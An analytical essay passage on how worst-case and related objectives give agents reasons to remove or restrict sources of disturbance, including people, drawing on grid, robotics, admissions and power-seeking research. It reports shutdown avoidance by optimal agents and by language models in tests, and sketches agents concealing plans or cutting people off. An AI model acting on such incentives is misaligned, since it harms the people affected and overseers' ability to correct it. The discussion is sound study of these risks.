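An operator can also influence disturbances by changing how heavily it uses its equipment. Power lines can both start fires and be destroyed by them. Zhao, Raut and colleagues (2026) note in *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Enhancing Power System Resilience during Wildfires* that investigators traced nearly half of California's 20 most catastrophic wildfires of recent decades to power-line failures. In dangerous weather, utilities therefore switch off the lines most at risk, which can leave customers without electricity for hours or days.

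The model covers 20 hours. Every hour, the operator decides which lines to switch on or off and how much power to send along each. A line in the fire zone that the fire has not yet reached stays in service for another hour with probability

$$\gamma - \beta\,|f|,$$

where $f$ is the power flowing through it. A line that the fire reaches fails, and a failed line stays out of service until the end. For the smaller of two test networks, $\gamma$ is 0.9989 and $\beta$ is 3 in the fire zone, so even an idle line has a 0.11 per cent chance of failing in an hour. The operator can make failure less likely but can't rule it out. A pure worst-case objective would give no credit for that. Zhao and colleagues instead minimize expected cost under the worst of three failure models, which differ in how strongly the flow affects the risk.

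They compared the resulting policy with two others in 1,000 simulated scenarios: one that plans ahead but ignores the effect of flow on failures, and one that minimizes only the current hour's cost. The resulting policy differed from the first of these as follows.

| Network | Measure | Effect of flow included | Effect ignored | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 nodes | Average cost ($) | 357 | 500 | 29% |
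| 54 nodes | Average cost, worst 5% of scenarios ($) | 1,822 | 2,000 | 9% |
| 138 nodes | Average cost ($) | 7,561 | 9,465 | 20% |
| 138 nodes | Average cost, worst 5% of scenarios ($) | 18,308 | 18,920 | 3% |

The hour-by-hour policy did about as badly as the one that ignored the effect. With the new policy, the average number of failed lines on the smaller network fell from 2.7 to 1.7, and the share of hours with no loss of supply rose from 52.5 to 71.2 per cent. The benefit is much smaller in the worst scenarios, which are the ones a worst-case planner cares about. The comparison also favours the new policy somewhat, because the simulation uses the same line-failure formula that the policy assumes.

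The policy works mainly by means other than cutting people off. In a scenario that Zhao and colleagues describe in detail, it switches on an additional line in the first hour, before anything has failed, which spreads the current over more lines. The cost function includes purchased power, switching operations and lost supply, but not fire damage. The operator in the model therefore weighs outages now against outages later, whereas an operator deciding on a real shutoff also considers the houses that a fire could burn.

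The model accounts for customers only through the penalty for lost supply. The results imply a penalty of about $10 for each megawatt lost in an hour, which equals the model's price for the same amount of energy, although Zhao and colleagues describe the penalty as significantly higher than the price. The units also look inconsistent. At the stated price, the smaller network's purchases of $54 would pay for about 5 megawatt-hours, yet the reported losses total 29 megawatt-hours and never averaged more than 1 per cent of demand in any hour. Comparisons between policies may still be valid despite such an error, but the dollar amounts are a poor guide to what an outage costs a household or a hospital. A realistic penalty would make the operator more reluctant to disconnect anyone and would make preventing failures more valuable, since a failed line can also disconnect people.

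### Reserves for wind power

The building manager sold reserves to a grid operator. *Network-Aware Reserve Procurement via Decision-Dependent Adaptive Robust Optimization* (Van Caelenberg, Stratigakos and Spyrou, 2026) examines the operator's side. Two decisions the operator makes the day before change the set of forecast errors that the reserves must cover. It can curtail wind power by scheduling less than the forecast, and it can leave part of the need for reserves unmet and accept a penalty.

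Suppose a group of wind farms is forecast to produce 100 megawatts, with an error of up to 20 megawatts either way. Upward reserves cover a shortfall in wind power, and downward reserves cover a surplus.

| Operator's decision | Errors that reserves must cover (MW) |
|---|---|
| Schedule all 100 MW | −20 to 20 |
| Curtail 10 MW | −10 to 30 |
| Curtail 20 MW | 0 to 40 |
| Curtail 20 MW and leave the downward need unmet | 0 only |

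Curtailment shifts the set without narrowing it. The new set does not lie inside the old one, so we can't use the nested-set argument to show that curtailment helps. Curtailment reduces the need for upward reserves but increases the need for downward ones. Other models that Van Caelenberg and colleagues cite cap the wind farms' actual output, which does cut off the top of the range.

In the last row the set has shrunk to a single point, but the wind is as variable as before. The operator has stopped preparing for a surplus, so the wind farms must reduce their output on the day if one occurs. The penalty, £5,000 per megawatt in the main tests, represents the cost of this reduction.

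Van Caelenberg and colleagues tested the model on a 29-node version of the British grid, using hourly data for 2023. They assumed only wind was uncertain and built the error ranges from 95 per cent prediction intervals, which contained 93.7 per cent of outcomes on average. They used the primitive-set method of Zhang and colleagues to move the decisions out of the uncertainty set. The model lowered the cost of energy and reserves by about 1 per cent on average compared with an existing method that ignores how reserves can relieve congestion.

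Despite the high penalty, much of the need for downward reserves went unmet. The shortfall averaged roughly 1,050 megawatts, and the penalties for it averaged £5.2 million an hour, over 80 per cent of the total cost. Nearly all of the shortfall arose at two nodes with a lot of wind power behind a line that was congested in 96 per cent of hours. At one of these nodes, the uncertainty set shrank to a single point in 65 per cent of hours. As with the regulator's hard limit, a higher penalty could not create capacity that the network lacked.

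When Van Caelenberg and colleagues reduced the penalty, the operator bought less downward reserve and left more of the surplus to the wind farms. They point out that the right penalty depends on what wind producers lose when they have to cut output, which varies with their contracts.

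## How expected cost, risk aversion and regret value the same removal

An agent that minimizes expected cost has an incentive to remove a source of disturbance, as does an agent with a worst-case objective. But the two may value its removal very differently. They also assign different values to making a disturbance less likely without ruling it out.

### The same pump under expected cost

Suppose the regulator faces only the first source, which in each period pushes by the full 5 with probability 0.01 and otherwise does nothing. The policy $u = -s$ is best for both agents, and removal again costs 25. The worst-case agent recovers this cost in 5 periods, as before. The expected-cost agent saves 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 per period, so it needs 500 periods.

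In general, let the push be $D$, its probability $p$ and the cost of removal $c$. Over $N$ periods, removal is worth $DN$ to the worst-case agent and $pDN$ to the expected-cost agent. They break even at

$$N = \frac{c}{D} \qquad\text{and}\qquad N = \frac{c}{pD},$$

so the expected-cost agent needs $1/p$ times as many periods, whatever the size of the push or the cost of removal. In an endless run with discounting, the expected-cost agent requires a discount factor above 0.998, compared with the worst-case agent's 0.8.

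The factor $1/p$ applies to a source that either pushes at full size or does nothing. For other sources, the factor is the largest push divided by the average size of a push. If the pump's pushes are spread evenly between −5 and 5, their average size is 2.5 and the expected-cost agent breaks even after 10 periods. If the pump pushes by 5 every time, in an unpredictable direction, the two agents break even after the same number of periods.

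The second source widens the gap. Suppose its pushes are spread evenly between −3 and 3, so the average deviation is 1.5 when it acts alone. When the first source also acts, the two pushes oppose each other half the time, and the average deviation is 5. Removing the first source therefore saves only 3.5 on average each time it would have acted, and the expected-cost agent needs about 714 periods. The worst-case agent assumes that the pushes never oppose each other, so it still counts a saving of 5 per period.

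### Less likely or impossible

Suppose maintenance costing 5 would cut the pump's probability of pushing from 0.01 to 0.001 per period. The totals over 1,000 periods with the first source alone, including the cost of each measure, are as follows.

| Measure | Probability of a push per period | Expected total | Worst-case total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.01 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Maintain | 0.001 | 10 | 5,005 |
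| Remove | 0 | 25 | 25 |

The expected-cost agent maintains the pump. It would remove the pump only if the run lasted more than 4,000 periods, because removal costs 20 more and saves a further 0.005 per period. The worst-case agent, which places no value on a lower probability, removes the pump.

A pure worst-case agent places no value on lowering the probability unless it falls to zero. The last step to zero is worth the full 5 per period, however small that step is. The agent therefore favours elimination over reduction even when, as here, reduction would prevent 90 per cent of the expected harm at a fifth of the price.

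Designers can soften this by leaving very improbable events out of the uncertainty set. Ignoring small probabilities is an old idea. Gollier, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *Risk and Choice*, find it among the eighteenth-century answers to a gambling paradox and again in modern standards of "acceptable risk", such as a chance of death below one in a million. If the designer ignored any push with a probability below 0.005 per period, maintenance would take the pump's pushes out of the set and be valued as highly as removal. The jump would move from zero to 0.005, and the agent would have a reason to lower the probability to just below 0.005 and no further.

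Such a cut-off means little without a time horizon. At 0.001 per period, the chance of at least one push in 1,000 periods is 63 per cent. Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, gives a similar calculation for burglaries in the United States. A given home's chance of being burgled is just under 1 per cent a year, but nearly 14 per cent over 15 years if the years are independent.

### Smaller losses and less likely losses

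Economists call these two kinds of prevention self-insurance, which reduces the size of a possible loss, and self-protection, which reduces its probability. Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker drew this distinction in 1972, and Courbage, Peter and colleagues (2025) still use it in *Prevention and Precaution*. A safe that limits what thieves can take is self-insurance, while a burglar alarm that deters them is self-protection. Many measures do some of both, and Gollier and colleagues give the examples of driving more slowly and wearing a bicycle helmet.

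In the regulator, a governor that cuts the pump's range from 5 to 1 is self-insurance, and maintenance that makes pushes rarer is self-protection. Only the governor can improve the worst case. Removal is the limit of both, because a loss of size zero is equivalent to a loss that never happens.

The distinction also matters for risk-averse agents, who prefer a certain amount to a gamble with the same average. Economists represent this preference with a utility function that rises more slowly as wealth increases, so each unit of money matters more to an agent who has less. Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984) proved in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* that a more risk-averse agent spends more on self-insurance but not necessarily more on self-protection.

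### Why a risk-averse agent may prevent less

Ehrlich and Becker had already noticed the reason. Self-protection costs the same whether or not the loss occurs, and it doesn't make the loss smaller. An agent that pays for self-protection and suffers the loss anyway is worse off than if it had done nothing, at a time when it can least afford the expense.

In Peter's example, someone with wealth of 200 has a 65 per cent chance of losing 100 and can pay 30 to lower that chance to 35 per cent. Expected wealth is 135 either way, so a risk-neutral person is indifferent. The variance is also the same. But paying changes the two possible outcomes from 200 and 100 to 170 and 70, so the good outcome becomes more likely while the bad one becomes worse.

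The next table extends Peter's example to agents with different attitudes to risk and adds a rare loss of the same size. It shows the most that each agent would pay.

| Utility of wealth $w$ | Cut 65% to 35% | Eliminate the 65% risk | Cut 1% to 0.1% | Eliminate the 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w$ (risk-neutral) | 30 | 65 | 0.9 | 1 |
| $\ln w$ | 27.4 | 72.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| $-1/w^3$ | 16.0 | 87.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
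| $-1/w^{10}$ | 6.0 | 95.6 | 19.1 | 43.0 |
| $-1/w^{100}$ | 0.6 | 99.6 | 2.3 | 95.3 |
| Worst outcome only | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Each agent is more risk-averse than the one in the row above. The more risk-averse the agent, the more it would pay to eliminate either risk, but the less it would pay to reduce the common risk.

As risk aversion increases, the value of reducing the rare risk first rises and then falls. A moderately risk-averse agent would pay well above the expected saving of 0.9, because the payment will almost certainly come out of wealth that the loss has not reduced. An extremely risk-averse agent cares about little except the outcome in which the loss occurs anyway, and paying for protection makes that outcome worse, so the agent offers less. The agent in the fifth row would pay 95.3 to eliminate a 1 per cent chance of losing 100, which is hard to recommend to anyone, and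 the pure worst-case objective is even more extreme.

Dionne and Eeckhoudt's example uses a quadratic utility function, under which only the average and the variance matter. A loss of size $L$ with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)L^2$, which is greatest at $p = 1/2$. Reducing a probability that is below one half therefore lowers the variance, while reducing it from 90 to 60 per cent raises the variance. As Gollier and colleagues report, risk aversion therefore increases self-protection in this example only if the probability of loss is below one half.

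In Peter's case, the average and the variance stay the same, so the choice depends on the agent's attitude to downside risk (risk concentrated at low levels of wealth). A prudent agent, meaning one that dislikes downside risk, declines the offer. Peter also reports a result by Eeckhoudt and Gollier that isolates this effect. If a risk-neutral agent would choose a level of protection that leaves the probability of loss at one half, every prudent agent chooses less protection.

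Researchers have since shown more generally that greater risk aversion raises self-protection when the probability of loss is below some threshold. Peter objects that this threshold is difficult to apply because it depends on the preferences of the agents being compared. Sweeney and Beard prove that for any two expected-utility agents, some technology leads the first to spend more on self-protection and another leads the second to spend more, so neither can be ranked as more cautious across all technologies. In a later survey, *The Self-Protection Problem*, Peter (2025) still describes clean predictions as "notoriously difficult" to derive.

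The timing of the payment also matters. If the agent pays in one period to prevent a loss in the next, the payment no longer makes the bad outcome worse. Menegatti found that risk aversion and prudence can then both encourage self-protection when the probability of loss is at most one half. But Peter showed that Eeckhoudt and Gollier's results hold again if the agent can save and borrow, because a prudent agent saves against the loss instead of preventing it.

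The experimental evidence is limited. Of the laboratory studies that Peter reviews, two found that prudence reduced self-protection and that risk aversion had no effect. A third also found that prudence reduced self-protection, but that risk aversion increased it, particularly when the probability of loss was below one half. Peter considers the lack of empirical work the biggest shortcoming of the literature.

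### When the probability is unknown

Risk aversion concerns gambles with known probabilities, while ambiguity aversion is a dislike of not knowing the probabilities. For example, an ambiguity-averse person prefers a 50 per cent chance of a prize to one that is equally likely to be 25 or 75 per cent.

*The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection* (Alary, Gollier and Treich, 2012) models an agent that calculates its expected utility under each probability it considers possible and gives extra weight to the unfavourable ones. At the extreme, only the worst probability counts, as in distributionally robust optimization. The paper proves that ambiguity aversion always raises the amount an agent will pay to eliminate a risk. It also raises self-insurance if the only possible outcomes are a loss and no loss.

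Whether ambiguity aversion increases or reduces self-protection depends on how the measure changes the possible probabilities. Alary and colleagues show that ambiguity aversion reduces self-protection if the measure lowers every possible probability by the same amount. Snow (*Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection*, 2011) assumes instead that the measure lowers them all by the same proportion, and finds that ambiguity aversion increases self-protection.

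Both effects appear in Peter's example if the 65 per cent chance of loss is only an average and the true chance is equally likely to be 45 or 85 per cent. The agent with utility $\ln w$ uses the average if it is ambiguity-neutral and plans for 85 per cent if it is extremely ambiguity-averse.

| Measure | Possible chances of loss afterwards | Most the neutral agent would pay | Most the averse agent would pay |
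|---|---|---|---|
| Lower both by 30 percentage points | 15% or 55% | 27.4 | 23.9 |
| Lower both by the same proportion | 24% or 46% | 27.4 | 32.1 |
| Eliminate the risk | 0% | 72.5 | 89.0 |

A cut of 30 points gives the same protection in both cases. But at 85 per cent the agent is more likely to pay for it out of reduced wealth, so an agent that plans for this case values the cut less. The proportional cut takes 39 points off the higher probability and only 21 off the lower one, so it helps most in the case the agent is worried about. Removal is a proportional cut of 100 per cent, and ambiguity aversion makes it more attractive.

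With more than two outcomes, the result of Alary and colleagues needs further conditions. The uncertainty must concern the probability of a single outcome, that outcome must be bad enough compared with the others, and the agent must become less risk-averse as its wealth grows. Under the same conditions, a measure that spreads the possible probabilities further apart is also worth less to an ambiguity-averse agent. Greater ambiguity aversion, like greater risk aversion, can therefore lead to less prevention when the agent can only make a loss less likely.

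### Regret and the mixed source

Minimax regret uses no probabilities, but it can still favour keeping a source that a worst-case agent would remove. It selects the action whose largest shortfall from the best action in hindsight is smallest. In the earlier example, the source may add 10 to the agent's payoff or subtract 5. If removal is free, the largest regret is 10 for removing the source and 5 for keeping it, so minimax regret favours keeping it.

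| Action | Regret if the source would add 10 | Regret if it would subtract 5 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the source | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Remove it | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The agent keeps the source because the lost gain from removing it would be greater than the loss from keeping it.

More generally, let the source add $G$ or subtract $L$, and let removal cost $c$, with $c$ below $L$. The largest regret is $L - c$ for keeping the source and $G + c$ for removing it. Removal is better when

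$$c < \frac{L - G}{2}.$$

The agent therefore never gives up any payoff to remove a source whose possible benefit is at least as large as its possible harm, however likely the harm is. With the probabilities from the earlier example reversed, the source would subtract 5 nine times out of ten and lower the agent's payoff by 3.5 on average, yet a minimax-regret agent would still keep it. An expected-payoff agent would give up any amount below 3.5 to remove it.

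Regret protects a source much less when it can only do harm. For the pump, $G$ is zero and $L$ is $5N$, so a removal costing 25 becomes worthwhile after 10 periods. The worst-case agent needs 5 periods, and the expected-cost agent needs 500 when pushes have a probability of 0.01.

Even this difference depends on which alternatives are used to measure regret. The calculation includes only keeping the pump and removing it. If it also includes inputs chosen with knowledge of every push, the best choice in hindsight is to keep the pump and cancel each push exactly, at no cost. The largest regret is then $5N$ for keeping the pump and 25 for removing it, and the break-even point returns to 5 periods. A designer who uses regret to discourage removal therefore has to specify the alternatives.

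Regret can also encourage prevention in models that do use probabilities. Peter cites work by Zheng in which a disproportionate aversion to large regrets raises the amount people will pay to reduce health risks. Someone who declines a precaution and then falls ill may regret that choice more than someone who pays for a precaution they turn out not to need. With the mixed source, the larger regret comes from removing it when it would have been beneficial.

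## When the source is a person or another agent

Suppose we replace the pump in the regulator example with a neighbour who draws water from the tank, sometimes pumps some back, and can shift the level by up to 5 in either direction in any period. The designer still writes $|w_1| \le 5$, and every earlier result still holds. Over ten periods, a worst-case agent would accept a penalty of up to 50 to cut the neighbour off.

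### What the bound leaves out

The bound is only a limit on how far the neighbour could move the level. The neighbour may need the water for a vegetable garden, may never have moved the level by more than 2, and may stop whenever anyone asks. The calculation still assumes the full 5, at the worst moment and in the worst direction. This assumption is harmless for rain, which has no intentions to misjudge, but it treats a cooperative neighbour as someone who always does as much damage as possible.

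The agent also ignores the neighbour's useful contributions unless the designer models them. Suppose the neighbour phones the operator about leaks, and without those calls the second source's range would rise from 3 to $r$. Cutting the neighbour off costs 25, so the worst total becomes $25 + 10r$, which is below the baseline of 80 as long as $r$ is less than 5.5. If $r$ is greater than 5.5, the agent leaves the neighbour connected. Even then, it values the calls only for lowering the worst case, and gives them no credit for improving the average day.

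The harm term $h(x)$ introduced earlier can bring back the neighbour's interests, but only as a price.

### Robots that freeze and robots that influence

A robot that works near people can get stuck if it treats the set of human actions as fixed. Suppose a delivery robot needs 4 seconds to pass through a doorway, and a person is standing 5 metres from the doorway. If the set includes walking in any direction at up to 1.5 metres per second, the person could cover 6 metres in that time and reach the doorway, so the robot waits. In a busy corridor, somebody is always within 6 metres of the doorway, and the robot never moves.

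Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) argued that better predictions of each person's path would not solve it. People in a crowd make room for one another, and a planner that ignores this can classify every path as unsafe even when a safe one exists.

The alternative is to let the set of human actions depend on the robot's plan. If the robot starts through the doorway, the person will probably slow down. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) applied this idea to driving in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. They approximated the human driver as someone who picks the best response to the robot car, using a reward function $R_H$ that they estimated from human driving. The robot car then chooses its own actions $u_R$ with that response in mind:

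$$\max_{u_R}\; R_R\big(u_R,\, u_H^*(u_R)\big), \qquad u_H^*(u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(u_R, u_H).$$

The optimization produced several manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. The car merged in front of a human driver to make them slow down, and it blocked two lanes so that they would move to a third. At an intersection it backed up slightly, which encouraged the human to go first. Sadigh and colleagues tested the planner with people in a driving simulator, and the results suggested that it could change their driving as intended.

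This car's model predicts one human response to each plan, so $U(x)$ has a single member and the plan has no margin for a driver who reacts differently. The car is therefore not a worst-case agent, but the experiment does show that an ordinary objective can lead a machine to restrict what a person does once the machine's model includes its own influence on that person. Backing up at an intersection gives the driver information and blocking two lanes takes away options, but as with the gauge and the damper, the optimization distinguishes them only by their effect on the car's reward.

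In *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024) modelled a person as having a goal and reacting to the robot's plan. The robot may exploit that reaction only while it has a backup manoeuvre that would keep the person safe. In a 39-dimensional simulation of a human and a robot arm sharing a table, their method was less conservative than one method that treated the human as a worst-case adversary, and it still had a high safety rate.

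The backup requirement protects the person from collisions but not their other interests. For example, a robot can satisfy the requirement and still always reach an object on the table before the person who wanted it.

### Agents rewarded for predictable surroundings

Some experiments reward a learning agent for making its surroundings predictable. In *SMiRL* (2021), Berseth, Geng and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the situations an agent had encountered and rewarded the agent for reaching situations that were likely under the model. With no reward for the task itself, agents learned to play Tetris, keep a simulated humanoid from falling and escape enemies in a maze. In these tasks, the agents mostly coped with disturbance or avoided it.

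In *Information is Power* (2021), Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues trained an agent that came closer to removing the source of disturbance. The agent sees only part of its world, and its objective also counts its uncertainty about objects out of view, so turning to face an empty corner doesn't help. It learned to seek out moving objects and stop them in a simulated building, and to shoot the monsters around it in a shooting game, though the researchers had given it no reward for either.

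Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) later made the drive towards order conditional. Their agent, described in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, switches between seeking and avoiding surprise, depending on which gives it more control over the disorder around it.

These agents minimize surprise or entropy, which measures average unpredictability, rather than worst-case loss. A source that pushes by 1 every period, in one of two equally likely directions, has an entropy of 1 bit per period. A source that has a 1% chance each period of pushing by 5 in a known direction, and otherwise does nothing, has an entropy of about 0.08 bits per period. An entropy-minimizing agent gains more by stopping the first source, while a worst-case agent gains more by stopping the second. The experiments show that agents can learn to eliminate sources of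 unpredictability when an objective rewards it, but they don't measure how strongly a worst-case objective would reward it.

A direct test would give a learning agent a worst-case objective and the means to restrict or remove a person, and record what the agent does. No such experiment appears to have been published. The nearest evidence is a calculation about university admissions.

### A school that anticipates gaming

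Strategic classification is the study of automated decisions about people who change their data to get a better result. An applicant might hire a tutor to learn test tricks. Earlier models treat the cost of such gaming as fixed. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) lets this year's admission rule affect what gaming will cost next year's applicants.

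The school scores each applicant as a weighted sum of features $x$, with weights $\beta$, and admits those who score high enough. In the main experiment, the features are an SAT score and the number of extracurricular activities, both measured in standard deviations. An applicant who would otherwise be rejected games the rule if doing so leads to admission and costs less than admission is worth. With the experiment's numbers, someone who changes only their SAT score would raise it by at most 1.15 standard deviations in the first year and $1.15\,\omega_1$ in the second. The uncertain quantity $\omega_1$ therefore measures how far applicants can raise their SAT scores, much like the range of a disturbance, and $\omega_2$ does the same for activities.

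The school knows only that $\omega$ will lie in

$$\Omega(\beta) = \{\omega \ge 0 : F\omega \le h + G\beta\},$$

which is a polyhedral set of the kind used for the road network. It chooses this year's weights to minimize its loss this year plus its worst-case loss next year. Next year, it can choose new weights after seeing what gaming then costs. This is a worst-case objective in which people generate the uncertainty and the agent can make the set smaller.

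Alhanouti and colleagues compared this school with one that ignores its effect on future costs. They ran 25 tests with 100 applicants each, using data they generated from published admissions statistics. The averages per 100 applicants were as follows:

| | Year 1, aware | Year 1, unaware | Year 2, aware | Year 2, unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 26.8 | 25.9 | 7.4 | 23.7 |
| Gaming by unqualified applicants | 13.4 | 24.6 | 2.3 | 16.5 |
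| Gaming by qualified applicants | 23.5 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The aware school makes slightly more mistakes in the first year and far fewer in the second, when its earlier choice has made gaming harder. Over both years, it makes 34.2 wrong decisions instead of 49.7.

Qualified applicants do worse under the aware school. Over the two years, 23.7 of them game its rule, compared with 11.0 for the unaware school. These are people who deserve admission but have to pay for coaching or something similar to get it. Admitting them counts as a success under the school's objective, and its loss doesn't include what they spent. The paper even presents its approximation's leniency towards this gaming as an advantage, since it "only reinforces the correct decision".

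The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. The tests drew next year's costs from the same set that the aware school had assumed, as in several of the earlier studies. The set also depends on the scale of the weights, which can't affect real applicants. With weights of 0.85 and 0.15, the paper's numbers give $\omega_1$ an upper limit of about 2.1. Halving both weights and the admission threshold lowers that limit to about 1.3 without changing any admission decision. Unless the model fixes the scale, a school could shrink its calculated uncertainty by writing the same rule in smaller numbers. Scale can't fully explain the results, because it doesn't affect first-year applicants, whose behaviour also differed between the two schools.

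### Resistance, retaliation and replacement

People can also respond to an attempt to restrict them. When colleges made standardized tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic, demand for test preparation fell. Alhanouti and colleagues cite evidence that families moved their spending to essay coaching and extracurricular activities. The model can represent this shift between channels of influence, because the weight on one feature can loosen the limits on another. But its applicants can only pay to change their data or leave it alone. They can't organize a protest, sue the school or apply elsewhere.

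If the source can respond more freely, $U(x)$ may grow. In the regulator, suppose the agent can spend 10 to limit the neighbour's range to 1, or 25 to cut the neighbour off. A neighbour who resents this might break the limit or reconnect the pipe, and then push by up to 9. Someone else might also take over the neighbour's connection.

| Agent's action and the response that the model allows | Largest push from the first source afterwards | Worst total, 10 periods |
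|---|---|---|
| Leave the neighbour alone | 5 | 80 |
| Limit, neighbour complies | 1 | 50 |
| Limit, neighbour may retaliate | 9 | 130 |
| Cut off, no response possible | 0 | 55 |
| Cut off, neighbour may reconnect and retaliate | 9 | 145 |
| Cut off, an equally disruptive user may take over | 5 | 105 |

If the model allows retaliation or replacement after every action, the agent's best choice is to leave the neighbour alone. The nested-set argument for intervening no longer applies, because retaliation adds disturbances outside the baseline set and a replacement leaves the set no smaller. The agent refrains however unlikely retaliation is, so a worst-case objective can make an agent very reluctant to provoke people.

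The same threat has the opposite effect if cutting the neighbour off leaves them unable to retaliate. Limiting the neighbour then has a worst total of 130 and cutting them off has a worst total of 55, so the agent cuts them off. Without the threat of retaliation, it would have chosen the limit.

Deterrence also requires the model to link retaliation to provocation. Suppose the designer isn't sure what might provoke the neighbour and allows a push of 9 in the baseline set. The worst total for doing nothing rises from 80 to 120. If cutting the neighbour off would still be final, the agent would now accept a loss of up to 90 to do it, instead of 50, so the neighbour's ability to fight back becomes another reason to remove them. A source that wants to deter a worst-case agent therefore needs to convince the agent that it would retaliate if attacked, and only then.

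All these results treat the neighbour's response as a fixed feature of the model. A real neighbour could anticipate the agent's decision and act first, for example by building a second connection before the agent cuts the existing one. If the agent expected this, it would have a reason to act early or conceal its plans. A model of that contest must include the neighbour's own objective, which the bound leaves out.

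### Whether the incentive amounts to power-seeking

An agent seems to be seeking power over people if it restricts them to control a tank more precisely. Researchers on AI risk have debated the broader claim of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals would find the same intermediate goals useful. Power is the most prominent candidate for such a goal.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the claim a mathematical form. They study Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define a state's power as the best reward the agent could go on to collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, and a state from which it can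 settle permanently in either of two states has a power of 2/3.

Their main result comes from counting. Suppose that an agent will end up permanently switched off, in room A or in room B, and that a designer assigns three different rewards to these outcomes. Of the six possible assignments, two give the highest reward to being switched off. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward therefore avoids being switched off under the other four. More generally, if one action leads to a set of long-run outcomes that contains a relabelled copy of another action's set, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the action with the larger set. Since shutdown is usually a single outcome, Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents tend to avoid it. (Researchers have also reported language models that obstructed shutdown in controlled tests, though not because of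 a worst-case objective.)

The theorem covers optimal behaviour in finite, fully observed environments. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents which give great weight to the future would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. Their result could even favour leaving people alone. In one of their examples, a robot avoids breaking a vase because a broken vase leaves it with fewer options, and removing a person is also hard to reverse.

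The argument for removing a source is narrower. It concerns the value of a smaller uncertainty set under one given objective, so it doesn't depend on counting goals. This affects which objections to the theorem also apply to the argument.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims, from weakest to strongest: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. On this view, Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown suggests that an agent already pursuing a catastrophic goal would resist being switched off, but not that agents would have such goals.

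This objection applies to the regulator too. The nested-set argument shows that removing a source of disturbance has value under the worst-case objective, but an agent with other objectives may still decline to do it. The incentive is also limited, because once nothing disturbs the tank, the agent gains nothing by controlling the neighbour's garden or the rest of the town.

Thorstad's other two objections concern the counting of states. Suppose that designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that agents tend to go there. Either designers can remove the danger by adding Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much like being switched off, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent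 will do.

An agent also doesn't act on rearrangements of its values. Thorstad compares helping an old lady across the street, valued at 1, with robbing her, valued at −100. Swapping these numbers gives a value function that favours robbery, but that doesn't mean someone who helps her could easily have become a robber. That depends on how the agent came by its values, which the theorem doesn't model.

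These are strong objections to predicting behaviour from the number of possible goals. They do not weaken the case for removal in the regulator, because removal would be worth 50 under the stated objective even if no other objective favoured it. Whether designers would choose that objective and that model of the neighbour remains an open question.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), an earlier version of the argument, is more relevant to that question. Thorstad objects that many models make agents wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to understand why they shouldn't, and that these models ignore the judgment of the people who design the agents. The regulator fits the first description. It has a precise figure for how far the neighbour can move the water but no way to represent the neighbour as someone it could ask to stop. In an engineered controller,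 this limitation comes from how the designer wrote the problem, and the controller doesn't need to be intelligent to act on it.

Thorstad expects moral understanding to prevent such errors in more capable systems. The evidence includes a conversation in which the language model GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. This is weak support because a model can state the right reasons and still act on an objective that omits them.

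Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that power-seeking can instead arise directly from a drive to reduce uncertainty and keep options open, even when power brings no immediate reward. They measure power as empowerment, the amount of information an agent's actions carry about what happens next. It is high where the agent can reliably produce many different results. They study AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward, and Self-AIXI, a version that learns partly by predicting its own behaviour.

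In their analysis, variational empowerment equals true empowerment minus the gap between the agent's current policy and the optimal one. As Self-AIXI learns, the gap closes and variational empowerment rises. They conclude that an ideal agent maximizes empowerment.

This last step is doubtful. Closing the gap raises variational empowerment to the true value, but it needn't raise the true value itself. An agent in a locked cell also closes the gap if it learns exactly how little it can do. To show that the agent would seek power, the proof would have to show that it prefers to be outside the cell. The paper includes no experiments, and its agents maximize expected reward. The agent that learned to halt moving objects is better evidence that a drive to reduce uncertainty can lead to control over other things, although its researchers chose that drive as its objective.

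Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sets out conditions under which power is a convergent goal. In this account, an agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. An agent that maximizes expected utility never does worse when lotteries are added to its options. But many pairs of situations can't be ranked by power, because different goals call for different kinds of power.

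| Kind of power | Chance of a good outcome if two of the three are good | Chance of a good outcome if only one is good |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out any one outcome, leaving the others equally likely | 1 | 1/2 |
| Raise any one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each | 4/5 | 3/5 |

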